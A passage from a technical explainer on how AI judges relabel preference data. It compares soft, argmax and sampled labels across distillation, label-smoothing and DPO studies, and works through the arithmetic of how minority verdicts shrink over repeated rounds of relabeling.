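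A developer of AI judges could try something similar by asking for a reason with each verdict, such as "B, because A moralizes". The photograph experiment doesn't guarantee that this would work for preferences, but it would give the next judge more than one number per pair.

A single number still affects training. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each logit is the model's current probability minus the label's. If the new judge gives A 50%, an argmax label of A pulls A's logit up with a strength of 0.5, and a soft label of 0.7 does so with a strength of 0.2. So the soft label acts at first like an argmax label with less weight. Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* that with two classes, this re-weighting of items is the main effect of distillation.

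Their analysis covers a student that also trains on the correct answers, with a teacher more confident of those answers than the student is. On a contested pair with no correct answer, the soft label also stops pulling the new judge once its probability reaches 70%, while an argmax label keeps pulling it towards 100%.

To separate the effects in tasks with more classes, Tang and colleagues built two artificial teachers. One kept the real teacher's confidence in the right answer for each item and spread the rest evenly over the other classes. The other kept the similarities between classes but not the differences between items. Tang and colleagues concluded that both kinds of information help the student.

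### Keeping the top or drawing at random

Someone who can't store a whole distribution might keep only its largest probabilities. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, examined this for language models that learn to predict the next token from a larger model's probabilities. With Llama 3's vocabulary, storing all of those probabilities for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes, so earlier projects kept only the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens at each position.

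The trouble with this shortcut shows up in the gradient. Let $p_i$ be the student's probability for token $i$, $t_i$ the teacher's, and $x_i$ the student's logit. With the full distribution, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = p_i - t_i$$

and training settles where the student matches the teacher. If the record keeps only a set $K$ of top tokens, the gradient for a token in the set becomes

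$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \Big(\sum_{j \in K} t_j\Big)\, p_i - t_i$$

For a token outside $K$, the last term is zero. The gradient is then always positive, so training lowers that token's probability towards zero however likely the teacher thought it. For a token inside $K$, the gradient vanishes at

$$p_i = \frac{t_i}{\sum_{j \in K} t_j}$$

which is higher than the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher gives five verdicts 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3%, and the record keeps the top two. The student learns 67% and 33% for those two and nothing for the others. An argmax label is the case $k = 1$, where the leading verdict goes to 100%.

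Anshumann and colleagues instead drew tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and stored how often each came up. A token with a probability of 3% may be missing from one record and over-represented in another, but its average share is 3%. The average gradient is therefore the same as with the full distribution. This requires drawing from the teacher's own probabilities or correcting the counts for any difference. Uncorrected counts from a judge sampled at a temperature below 1 would have a bias like that of the top-$k$ record.

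For any one item, keeping the most likely tokens is more accurate than sampling. Anshumann and colleagues prove that if $a$ is the total probability of the tokens kept, the summed absolute error after rescaling is $2(1-a)$, which is smallest when the kept tokens are the most likely ones. If a judge gives A a 70% probability and B 30%, an argmax label is off by 0.6. A sampled label is off by 0.6 when it comes out A and by 1.4 when it comes out B, for an average of 0.84. But the argmax errors all favor A, while the sampling errors tend to cancel, so when the labels are averaged over 1,000 such pairs, argmax is still off by 0.6 and sampling is typically off by about 0.02.

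In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter teacher trained students a tenth of its size. The table gives the students' loss on text, their calibration error, and the angle between the gradient from each record and the gradient from the full distribution.

| Record of the teacher's distribution | Loss | Calibration error | Gradient angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 tokens | 3.04 | 10.6% | not measured |
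| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% | 58° |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% | 48° |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% | 30° |
| 12 sampled tokens | 2.75 | 0.8% | 4° |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% | 0° |

A student trained on the text alone had a loss of 2.81, so keeping only the teacher's top 12 tokens was worse than having no teacher. The gradient from the top 12 was also 2.4 times as long as it should have been. "12 sampled tokens" means an average of 12 different tokens from about 50 draws.

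Simple repairs to the top-$k$ record only partly helped. With 50 tokens kept, spreading the missing probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary cut the calibration error to 0.4% but raised the loss to 2.85. Putting it in a single "everything else" category gave the same calibration error and a loss of 2.77.

The algebra holds for any number of categories, so argmax labels are biased for verdicts just as they are for tokens. But a distribution over two or five verdicts, unlike one over tokens, is small enough to store in full, and a labeler who can read it doesn't need to sample. Sampling is useful mainly when an interface returns only the judge's final answer.

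The 4° figure doesn't apply to sampled labels either. It came from about 50 draws at every position in a large batch of text, whereas a sampled label is one draw per item, and the set may contain only a few thousand items. One draw gives the same expected gradient as the soft label, and hence the same expected loss up to a constant, but its gradient is much noisier.

The teachers were also almost perfectly calibrated. They had been trained only to predict text, and Anshumann and colleagues note that training such a model to be an assistant can worsen its calibration. AI judges have usually had this further training, and an unbiased record of their probabilities preserves their overconfidence.

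### Why equal doubt on every item is no substitute

If the benefit of soft labels were only that they stop a model from becoming too certain, there would be a much cheaper way to get it. Label smoothing moves a fixed share $\alpha$ of each hard label's probability to an even spread over all $K$ classes:

$$\text{label}_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k = y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $y$ is the stored verdict. With two verdicts and $\alpha = 0.6$, every A becomes 70/30. On 1,000 pairs where the judge really is split 70/30, that reproduces the soft labels exactly. On the other set of 1,000 pairs, where the judge was certain of A on 700 and of B on 300, it invents doubt on all of them.

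*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) argues that distillation is a learned form of label smoothing, and reports that a version with no teacher did about as well as ordinary distillation. Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, compared the two methods on four text classification tasks and found that smoothing made students less confident, while distillation usually made them more confident than training on the original labels did, even when teacher and student were the same size. A student's confidence also depended on which teacher it had. This suggests that a judge trained on its predecessor's labels will inherit the predecessor's overconfidence, which matters more if the process repeats.

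*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026), a study of human disagreement, compares smoothing with soft labels most directly. It uses ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 human judgments of whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli trained the same small language model on majority votes, on majority votes smoothed at five strengths, and on the full distributions of votes. Kohli then measured the correlation between the entropy of the model's answers and the entropy of the human votes on new pairs. A high correlation means the model's answers are more uncertain on pairs that people disagree about more.

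The correlation was 0.487 for majority votes, between 0.446 and 0.489 for the five strengths of smoothing, and 0.643 for soft labels. Smoothing didn't help because it gives every label the same entropy, so the labels don't show which pairs are more contested. Rescaling the trained model's probabilities with a single temperature didn't help either.

Smoothing brought the predicted distributions closer to the human ones on average, but only by improving the fit on some pairs while worsening it on others. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the KL divergence from the human votes was 0.143 on the most contested third of pairs, slightly better than the 0.167 for soft labels. On the clearest third, it was 0.265, compared with 0.121 for soft labels.

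A developer who looked only at common measures could miss this. Accuracy was nearly the same for every kind of label. Calibration error against the majority vote was lowest with majority-vote training, at 0.036, versus 0.098 for soft labels, but that measure penalizes a model for assigning 62% probability to an answer that 62% of people chose.

Kohli also varied the number of annotators behind each soft label. Soft labels from the full pool of annotators improved on majority votes, and the table shows how much of that improvement each number of annotators achieved. "Match" is closeness to the human distribution, and "ranking" is the entropy correlation. The safety data come from DICES-990, which has 990 chatbot conversations rated safe or unsafe and a full pool of 58 annotators.

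| Annotators per item | Sentence pairs: match | Sentence pairs: ranking | Safety: match | Safety: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

About 10 annotators are enough for a good match, which depends mostly on the size of the majority. Finding the contested items takes 20 to 50 annotators because it depends more on the smaller shares. The safety result is good evidence that the single number in a two-way label is worth keeping. With the full pool, the entropy correlation rose from 0.440 to 0.771. Kohli calls this part exploratory, and he did not test label smoothing on the safety data.

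A labeler who counts a judge's repeated verdicts probably faces the same trade-off, with draws in place of annotators.

Kohli improved the match by adding a third of a vote to each of the three answers before computing shares, so an answer that none of ten annotators had chosen got 3% instead of zero. With ten annotators, this correction achieved 99% of the improvement in match and 87% of the improvement in ranking.

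Cleaning the votes with a method that assumes one true answer leaves little probability on the less likely verdicts. On DICES-350, the smaller companion set, the standard Dawid–Skene method put more than 99% of the probability on a single verdict for 98% of conversations.

These were small text classifiers trained on human votes, and Kohli lists generative language models as untested. His labels also had no order, unlike those on a harm scale, where a split between 3 and 4 may only mean that people use the scale differently.

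Smoothing can also do damage earlier, when a developer uses it to train the teacher. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that teachers trained this way can be more accurate and still produce worse students. Smoothing pulls examples of a class into a tight cluster at equal distances from the other classes, which erases the differences between, say, a 2 that looks like a 3 and a 2 that looks like a 7. Later researchers disputed this, and *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) attributes the harm to distillation at raised temperatures. A developer who wants a less confident judge should still be wary of smoothing its training labels if the judge will later label data.

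### When the teacher is too sure

All of these benefits depend on the teacher giving some probability to classes other than its top choice. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) compares small and large image classifiers. The large ones were more confident and gave the remaining classes more similar probabilities, though they ranked those classes in roughly the same order as the small ones. This helps explain why a more accurate teacher sometimes produces a worse student.

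Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a two-step correction in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*. They first fine-tune the teacher with a reward for entropy on items it gets wrong or is unsure about, leaving it confident on easy ones. Then, wherever its leading answer is still wrong, they move part of that answer's probability to the correct one. The amount moved is the smaller of half the wrong answer's probability and 70% of its lead over the correct answer. If the teacher gives 90% to a wrong answer and 5% to the right one, the student trains on 45% for the wrong answer and 50% for the right one.

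The gains were large where there were many classes. On a set of bank customers' questions with 77 categories, a small student's accuracy rose from 80.8% with ordinary distillation to 91.2% with the corrected teacher, even though that teacher was slightly less accurate than the original. This fits a point that *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws from earlier theory: the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the most accurate.

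The correction did little when there were few classes. Accuracy went from 94.3% to 94.1% on news articles with four topics, and from 89.1% to 89.2% on one of two yes/no tasks. Kim and colleagues explain that with two answers, taking probability from the wrong one is almost the same as changing the temperature.

The method has two further problems for relabeling. First, both steps require the correct answer, and a pair like the one about hiring doesn't have one. If a developer used the majority verdict instead, the second step would treat every minority verdict from the judge as a mistake and move that item's label towards the majority. Second, the students became underconfident overall. Their calibration error on the bank questions was 0.359, compared with 0.039 for the best competing method, although they were much less confident than the others when they were wrong. If a judge's 30% should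 mean three people in ten, the method replaces one distortion with another. Fitting the judge's probabilities to repeated human ratings before the labeling starts is therefore still the better fix.

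## Training the next judge for one round on each kind of label

Suppose the labeler has calibrated the old judge, so that its 70/30 split on the hiring pair is a fair estimate of how people would divide. The new judge has to learn that split from a stored label. How much of the split it learns in one round of training depends on the kind of label, how often training repeats the same label, and what the developer wants the new model to do.

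### Where each label pulls the new judge

Take a judge that works as a classifier, choosing among a fixed set of verdicts. Let $p_k$ be the old judge's probability for verdict $k$ and $q_k$ the new judge's. The cross-entropy loss for a soft label is

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

For argmax and sampled labels, the loss has only the stored verdict's term, which is $-\log q_m$ for the most likely verdict $m$ or $-\log q_y$ for a sampled verdict $y$.

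Differentiating each loss with respect to the new judge's logit for verdict $k$ gives

$$\text{soft: } q_k - p_k \qquad \text{argmax: } q_k - \mathbf{1}[k=m] \qquad \text{sampled: } q_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On the hiring pair, the soft gradient vanishes at 70/30 and the argmax gradient only at 100% for A.

Many preference judges are reward models, which give each response a single score. The gap between two scores determines the probability that one response beats the other, through the Bradley–Terry model:

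$$q_A = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. The loss is the same cross-entropy with two verdicts:

$$-p_A \log \sigma(r_A-r_B) - (1-p_A)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

At $p_A = 0.7$ the loss is lowest when the gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, equal to the gap between the old judge's logits. An argmax label sets $p_A$ to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. If a developer uses the scores to train a chatbot, an inflated gap also exaggerates the reward for writing like A.

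### Why sampling gives the same answer on average

A sampled label comes out as verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$, so its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\log q_y\right] = \sum_k p_k\,(-\log q_k) = L_{\text{soft}}$$

The same averaging works for the gradient. The expected value of $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is $p_k$, so the expected gradient is $q_k - p_k$, as with the soft label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove both equalities and work out how much noise the sampling adds. If $q$ and $p$ are the two distributions written as vectors, and $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for the drawn verdict and zeros elsewhere, the average squared length of the gradient is

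$$\mathbb{E}\,\|q-e_y\|^2 = \|q-p\|^2 + 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

The first term on the right is the squared length of the soft label's gradient, and the rest is noise. The noise is 0.02 for a 99/1 split, 0.42 for 70/30 and 0.50 for 50/50, so it is greatest on the contested items.

Suppose the new judge has already reached 70/30 on the hiring pair. A soft label no longer changes it. A sampled A still pushes A's logit up with a strength of 0.3, and a sampled B pushes it down with a strength of 0.7. In ten typical draws, the seven upward pushes of 0.3 and the three downward pushes of 0.7 cancel exactly.

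The argmax gradient has no sampling noise, but it differs from the soft gradient by 0.3 in A's favor at every step, so the error never averages out.

These equalities hold for a new judge with given weights, before it has adapted to a particular draw of labels. With resampled labels, the next pass may give the other verdict, so the new judge minimizes its long-run loss by predicting 70/30. Frozen samples give the same verdict on every pass, so a model large enough to memorize the items can lower its loss by becoming certain of each sampled verdict. On the 1,000 contested pairs, it would become certain of A on about 700 and of B on about 300.

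If the developer makes only one pass over the data, each label is used only once, so freezing the sampled labels is equivalent to resampling them.

### Ten thousand photographs

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared these labels on CIFAR-10H, the same 10,000 small photographs with human votes that they used in their shuffling experiment. They trained an image network from scratch on 80% of the photographs for 200 passes, tested it on the rest, and repeated the main comparison with ten random seeds. They mainly measured the soft negative log-likelihood (lower is better), which is $L_{\text{soft}}$ on the test photographs with the human votes as $p$.

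| Training label | Soft negative log-likelihood | Accuracy | Calibration error | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Resampled | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.29 |
| Majority vote with label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.21 |

Soft and resampled labels performed alike, as the derivation predicts, and the small difference between them is well within chance ($p = 0.70$). Training on majority votes, which are the argmax labels here, lowered accuracy by about one point but worsened the match with the human votes much more. Smoothing restored part of that match but made the network worse at identifying which photographs people disagreed about. Kohli found the same pattern with text.

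The researchers then kept each sampled label for more passes before drawing a new one. The loss was 0.503 with a new draw on every pass, 0.546 with a new draw every 5 passes, 0.605 every 10 and 0.669 every 50. In all five seeds, the loss was higher at each of the longer intervals than with a new draw on every pass.

A stored dataset with one draw per item is the frozen case, and it is more extreme than anything in that test. Even at 50 passes per draw, each photograph received four draws over the run, while a labeler who runs a judge once per item, saves the verdicts and trains on the file for many passes uses only one draw per item. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 0.505 for resampled labels in defense of such a file. But the number of passes matters a great deal, and someone who fine-tunes a judge for two or three passes repeats each label far less than these researchers did.

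### When there are only a few votes

A soft label made from few votes is only a rough estimate. To study how much this matters, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per photograph from the full distributions. They compared averaging the votes into a soft label with two ways of using one vote per pass. The first draws a vote at random each time. The second, which they call multipass, shuffles the votes and goes through them in order, so that each vote appears once before any repeats.

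| Votes per photograph | Soft label | Random vote each pass | Multipass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Single votes gave the lower loss in every row, and so did multipass with a different shuffled order. The advantage tended to be larger on photographs where the few votes misrepresented the full distribution, although that correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16). Random noise can't fully explain the advantage, because multipass follows a fixed order. The consistent direction is only suggestive, because with five seeds per setting, none of the twelve comparisons is significant after correction for multiple testing.

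For an AI judge, the nearest equivalent is a labeler that has sampled ten reasoning chains per pair. The labeler could store all ten verdicts instead of only their average, such as 0.7, and training could cycle through them. This requires no extra queries, and the verdicts can still be averaged later.

All these results come from human votes on pictures, with one dataset and one network design. People presumably disagree about these photographs because the images are small and unclear, which is different from disagreeing about whether a chatbot should moralize.

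### The same comparison on text

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared soft labels with majority votes on the more contested photographs from CIFAR-10H and on two text datasets. The text datasets were ChaosNLI, the sentence pairs that Kohli used, and POPQUORN, in which about seven people rated how polite each text was. The researchers kept a pretrained model's representation of each item fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, with ten seeds. This isolates the effect of the labels, but fine-tuning a whole judge gives it more freedom to memorize.

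| Dataset | Accuracy, majority → soft | KL divergence from human votes, majority → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| Politeness | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| Photographs | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

With soft labels, accuracy improved on the sentence pairs and didn't change significantly on the other two sets. The new classifier's predictions matched human votes more closely on all three. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but in their results that is the reduction for the photographs alone. The reductions for the two text sets were 13% and 16%, so the average is about 20%. The classifier's entropy also followed human disagreement more closely. On the sentence pairs, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still low.

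*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison, using models closer to the kind that would serve as a judge. It tested 14 methods of fine-tuning small language models and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 on six text datasets, on subjects such as hate speech, misogyny and areas of law. Training on soft labels and treating every vote as a separate training example, two of the simplest methods, did best. Both beat training on majority votes in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Most of the exceptions involved measures that score only the leading answer.

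With LLaMA, separate votes did better than soft labels on two of the datasets. This is surprising because the losses on all the votes for one item add up to the soft-label loss multiplied by the number of votes, so the two methods differ only in how training spreads the votes over its steps. Kurniawan and colleagues trained longer on soft labels to check whether the extra steps explained the gain, but this didn't reproduce it. They suggest that a large model benefits from being free to fit one vote at a time, but they haven't tested this. Training on separate votes also takes more compute, since 100 votes per item make the training set 100 times larger.

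### An early test with an AI judge

People supplied the votes in all of these experiments. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model as the judge when they compared label types in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harm. For each of 182,831 prompts, the judge read two responses and one of 16 written principles, and chose the less harmful response. They trained a reward model on these judgments and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used its scores to train the chatbot.

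When the judge answered without written reasoning, soft labels made from its probabilities led to much better results than labels of 0 and 1. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and they found reasonable calibration on a separate set of 438 comparison questions. The judge was a pretrained model without assistant training, which may have helped its calibration.

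When the judge reasoned first, the researchers clamped its near-certain probabilities, replacing anything above an upper limit or below a lower limit with the limit itself. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, but the researchers used 40% and 60%, which helped more. Without clamping, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

The paper describes these comparisons in a few sentences as qualitative observations, without a table, and doesn't quantify "much better". The results are for the final chatbot, so they don't show whether the reward model kept the judge's minority verdicts. The two settings also can't be compared directly, because the judge that reasoned was a different model, already trained as a helpful assistant.

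Clamping is a poor way to preserve a 30% share. Suppose 70% of reasoning chains argue for A on the hiring pair, and the labeler draws one chain. With limits of 40% and 60%, the label is 0.6 if the chain argues for A and 0.4 if it argues for B, for an average of

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$$

A pair on which every chain argues for A gets 0.6. The labels for the two pairs should be 30 points apart but end up 6 points apart. Clamping keeps the reward model from learning a score gap above $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, which probably explains why it calmed the chatbot. But a new judge trained on the same labels would give 40% probability to verdicts that the old judge never reaches.

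### Soft labels when the new model writes text

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reward model and trains a chatbot on preference pairs directly. Let $\pi(A)$ be the probability that the chatbot in training writes response A, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ the probability that a fixed copy from before training writes it. The chatbot's implied preference for A is

$$h = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

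where $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. The quantity $\sigma(h)$ then takes the place of $q_A$. With an argmax label of A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(h)$. A variant called conservative DPO uses a soft label in the ordinary way:

$$-p_A\log\sigma(h) - (1-p_A)\log\sigma(-h)$$

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes another use of the soft label. In the DPO loss it replaces the preferred response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses, $\pi(A)^{p_A}\pi(B)^{1-p_A}$, and it replaces the other response's probability with the same average, weights swapped. When the two averages are divided, most of the exponents cancel, and the loss becomes

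$$-\log\sigma\big((2p_A-1)\,h\big)$$

The factor $2p_A - 1$ is 0.4 at 70/30 and zero at 50/50, so an evenly split pair has no effect on training. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the chatbot towards A on the hiring pair, with the same $\beta$ throughout.

| Chatbot's current $\sigma(h)$ | Argmax label | Soft label, conservative DPO | Soft label, geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
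| 70% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.12 |

The two soft methods act identically at the start of training. Conservative DPO then stops raising the judge's preference at 70%, and lowers it if it goes higher. The geometric average uses the soft label to weight each pair and keeps raising the preference without stopping, so its optimum is the same as for an argmax label.

That was the better choice for writing text. The researchers had Google's PaLM 2-L judge each pair in both orders, averaged its probabilities to get soft labels, and rounded those to get argmax labels. Most soft labels on standard datasets were above 0.95, so the researchers built more closely matched pairs. On one dataset of plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a movie, the judge preferred the trained model's plan to GPT-4's on 66% of prompts after ordinary DPO, 36% after conservative DPO and 72% after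 the geometric version. PaLM 2-L did both the labeling and the testing, so these figures measure how well each method matched the labeler's own preferences.

The methods ranked differently when the researchers used the same models to predict which of two plans the judge would prefer. Ordinary DPO was right on 94% of pairs like those in its training data, but on only 62% of pairs with plans by GPT-4 and 66% with plans by GPT-3.5. Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that matching a 70/30 split does not help a chatbot set to write its most likely response, and may hurt it if the training data contain many mediocre responses. A judge's job is to predict preferences, so a developer who wants the next judge to keep the 30% should use conservative DPO, even though it did badly at writing plans.

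### When argmax labels are better

Argmax labels have done badly so far, but most of these tests used the human split as the target. If an item has a right answer and the minority verdicts are mistakes, relabeling is meant to remove them, and there is a proof that it can.

*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) considers items that belong to one of two classes. A straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, with a gap on both sides. Each label is flipped independently with the same probability $f$, which is below one half. A first model trains on these noisy labels and predicts a class for every training item. A second model then trains using only the predicted classes, which are argmax labels.

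The second model can be more accurate because the flips have no consistent direction. The first model averages over many items, so the flips largely cancel and it finds roughly the right boundary. It then corrects many wrong labels on items far from the boundary, and its errors are mostly on items close to it. If the predicted labels contain fewer errors than the originals, the second model trains on better data than the first did.

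The theorem guarantees an improvement when $f$ is close enough to one half and the number of items $n$ lies in a certain range. With $d$ as the number of input features, and leaving out constants and the effect of how far apart the classes are, the range is

$$\frac{d}{(1-2f)^2}\log\frac{d}{(1-2f)^2} \;\lesssim\; n \;\lesssim\; \frac{d^2}{(1-2f)^2}$$

Below the lower limit, the first model may be no better than the labels it learned from. Das and colleagues think the upper limit may only reflect their method of proof.

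Retraining helps more when the classes are well separated. In one example with 300 items and 40% of labels flipped, it raised accuracy from 89% to 97.7% when the classes were well apart. When they were closer together, accuracy stayed at 68% because the first model had corrected too few labels.

They also tried the method on real data whose labels they had randomly altered to protect privacy. In one version they retrained on all the predicted labels, and in another only on the items whose predicted label matched the noisy one. The table shows accuracy at the highest noise level they tested on each dataset.

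| Dataset | Noisy labels | All predicted labels | Only labels that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 categories | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| News articles, 4 topics | 54.5% | 60.0% | 65.9% |

On the first dataset, 33% of the noisy labels were correct, compared with 59% of the predicted labels and 76% of the labels where the two matched. These are large gains for a method that needs no new labels, although the main experiments used a set of clean labels to decide when to stop training.

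This is a strong argument for argmax labels on items with a checkable answer, such as whether a summary contains an invented fact. It applies to AI judges only where their errors resemble random flips. A judge that prefers the first response, or the longer one, makes the same mistake on every similar item, which averaging can't cancel. The proof also compares argmax labels only with the original noisy labels, so it doesn't show whether soft predictions from the first model would have done better still.

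On contested pairs, the same mechanism removes the minority labels. The 1,000 pairs like the hiring pair have frozen samples of about 700 As and 300 Bs. A model that assumes one right answer would treat these labels as if A were always correct and someone had flipped 30% of them. The first model would therefore predict A for every pair. Keeping only the labels that agreed with its predictions would delete every B, and the researcher would see this as successful cleaning.

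### Mixing sampled and soft labels

Soft labels don't always win even when the aim is to imitate the teacher. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, trained small language models on the next-token probabilities of larger ones, using a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\lambda L_{\text{soft}} + (1-\lambda)(-\log q_y)$$

Here $y$ is a token sampled from the teacher. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned from an 8-billion-parameter one, its average score on four reasoning benchmarks was 16.4 with sampled tokens alone, 23.3 with soft labels alone and 24.2 with a fixed mixture. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were 52.5, 51.9 and 53.6. The mixture scored highest for both students, even though it made them match the teacher's probabilities less closely on text the teacher wrote.

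The researchers explain this by distinguishing two kinds of points in a text, which they call bridges and gardens. At a bridge, the next token has to be exact. For example, a plus sign in place of a minus ruins the rest of a calculation. In a garden, several words would work equally well. Soft labels preserve the variety in gardens but can leave some probability on a seriously wrong token at a bridge. Sampled tokens teach the student to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens, so when it writes on its own, it drifts less often into text unlike anything the teacher wrote.

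A sampled label has the same expected loss as a soft one, so any mixture of the two does too. With unlimited data and a student able to match the teacher exactly, the mixture should make no difference. The researchers acknowledge this and attribute the differences to finite data and the students' limited capacity.

This explanation doesn't apply to a judge that outputs only a verdict, because no text follows the verdict for an error to affect. It could apply to a judge that writes out its reasoning, where an early mistake may lead to the wrong verdict. A developer training such a judge might mix the labels for the reasoning and keep a soft label for the verdict.

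One of the adaptive versions suits minority verdicts better than a fixed mixture. It sets $\lambda$ in proportion to the teacher's entropy, so the soft label has the most weight where the teacher is least certain. It scored 25.2 with Llama and 54.3 with Qwen, and reversing the rule hurt performance. With verdicts, it would keep more of the distribution on the hiring pair than on a pair with a planted error. However, the study did not test verdicts, and a single sampled verdict in the mixture would still shift each stored label. With equal weights, a 70/30 pair would become 85/15 if the draw was A and 35/65 if it was B.

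### How accuracy can rise while the minority share falls

Accuracy depends only on which verdict gets the highest probability. A new judge that gives A 51% on the hiring pair is as accurate as one that gives it 99%, so accuracy can't show that the 30% has been lost.

Argmax labels treat a near tie as a certainty, which removes minority verdicts but can also improve accuracy. When the old judge favors response A 52/48 and the new judge starts at 50/50, an argmax label pulls the new judge towards A with a strength of 0.5, and a soft label with a strength of 0.02. If A is the better response, the argmax label makes the new judge much more likely to end up preferring it.

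Suppose two new judges label the 1,000 contested pairs, and the true split between verdicts A and B is 70/30 on each. The first judge, trained on argmax labels, gives 99/1 every time. The second, trained on soft labels, gives about 71/29 on 950 pairs and 45/55 on the other 50. The first picks the leading verdict on every pair and the second on 95% of them, so the first is more accurate. But the second has a lower, and therefore better, soft negative log-likelihood, at 0.62 compared with 1.39. If each judge then supplied one sampled label per pair for the next round, the first judge's labels would include about 10 Bs and the second's about 300.

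## The arithmetic of minority verdicts over many rounds

If a judge no longer gives B verdicts, its successor won't either, because it learns only from the labels it gets. To follow a minority verdict over many rounds, we can assume an ideal next judge that adds no errors or preferences of its own. When this judge can't tell items apart, it gives each one the average of their labels. If seven of ten look-alike pairs are labeled A and three are labeled B, it assigns 70% to A and 30% to B on all ten.

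Let $p$ be the probability of the minority verdict before a round, $p'$ the probability after it, and $n$ the number of labels averaged. This $n$ can be far smaller than the dataset. A file of 100,000 pairs may hold 5,000 that resemble the hiring pair and one that resembles no other, for which $n$ is 1. Sampling more verdicts per pair raises $n$, so ten verdicts on each of ten similar pairs give $n = 100$. Drawing new verdicts on every pass through the data also raises $n$.

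### Soft labels and argmax labels

With soft labels at a temperature of 1, every label in the group has $p$ on B, so the average is $p$ as well:

$$p' = p$$

A soft label of 0.30 stays at 0.30 through any number of rounds, whatever the size of the group, even if it was wrong to begin with. This requires the exact probabilities. A "soft" label estimated from ten draws is an average of ten sampled labels and behaves like sampled labels.

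Soft labels still lose information if the judge treats different items as the same. In the set where the old judge was certain of A on 700 pairs and of B on 300, a successor that couldn't tell the pairs apart would label all of them 70/30. B would keep its 30% share of the dataset, but no later judge could recover which 300 pairs the old judge had labeled B.

Argmax labels follow a cruder rule:

$$p' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p < \tfrac12 \\ 1 & \text{if } p > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

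The size of the group doesn't matter, and one round is enough to remove B from every 70/30 pair.

A real dataset usually loses less than that at first, because its items vary. Suppose B's probability is spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 across the pairs, with the same mean of 0.30. B's probability exceeds one half on a sixth of the pairs, so its share of the labels falls from 30% to about 17% instead of to zero. If the next judge can tell those pairs from the rest, it becomes certain of B on them and certain of A elsewhere, and B's share stays at 17% indefinitely. If it can't, it gives B a probability of 17% on every pair, and the second round of argmax labels removes B altogether. A developer who checks only after the first round would see 17% in both cases.

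### Sampled labels

With sampled labels at a temperature of 1, the labeler draws $n$ verdicts for the group, each of them B with probability $p$. The number of Bs, $K$, follows a binomial distribution, and the next judge's probability is $K/n$. Its mean and variance are

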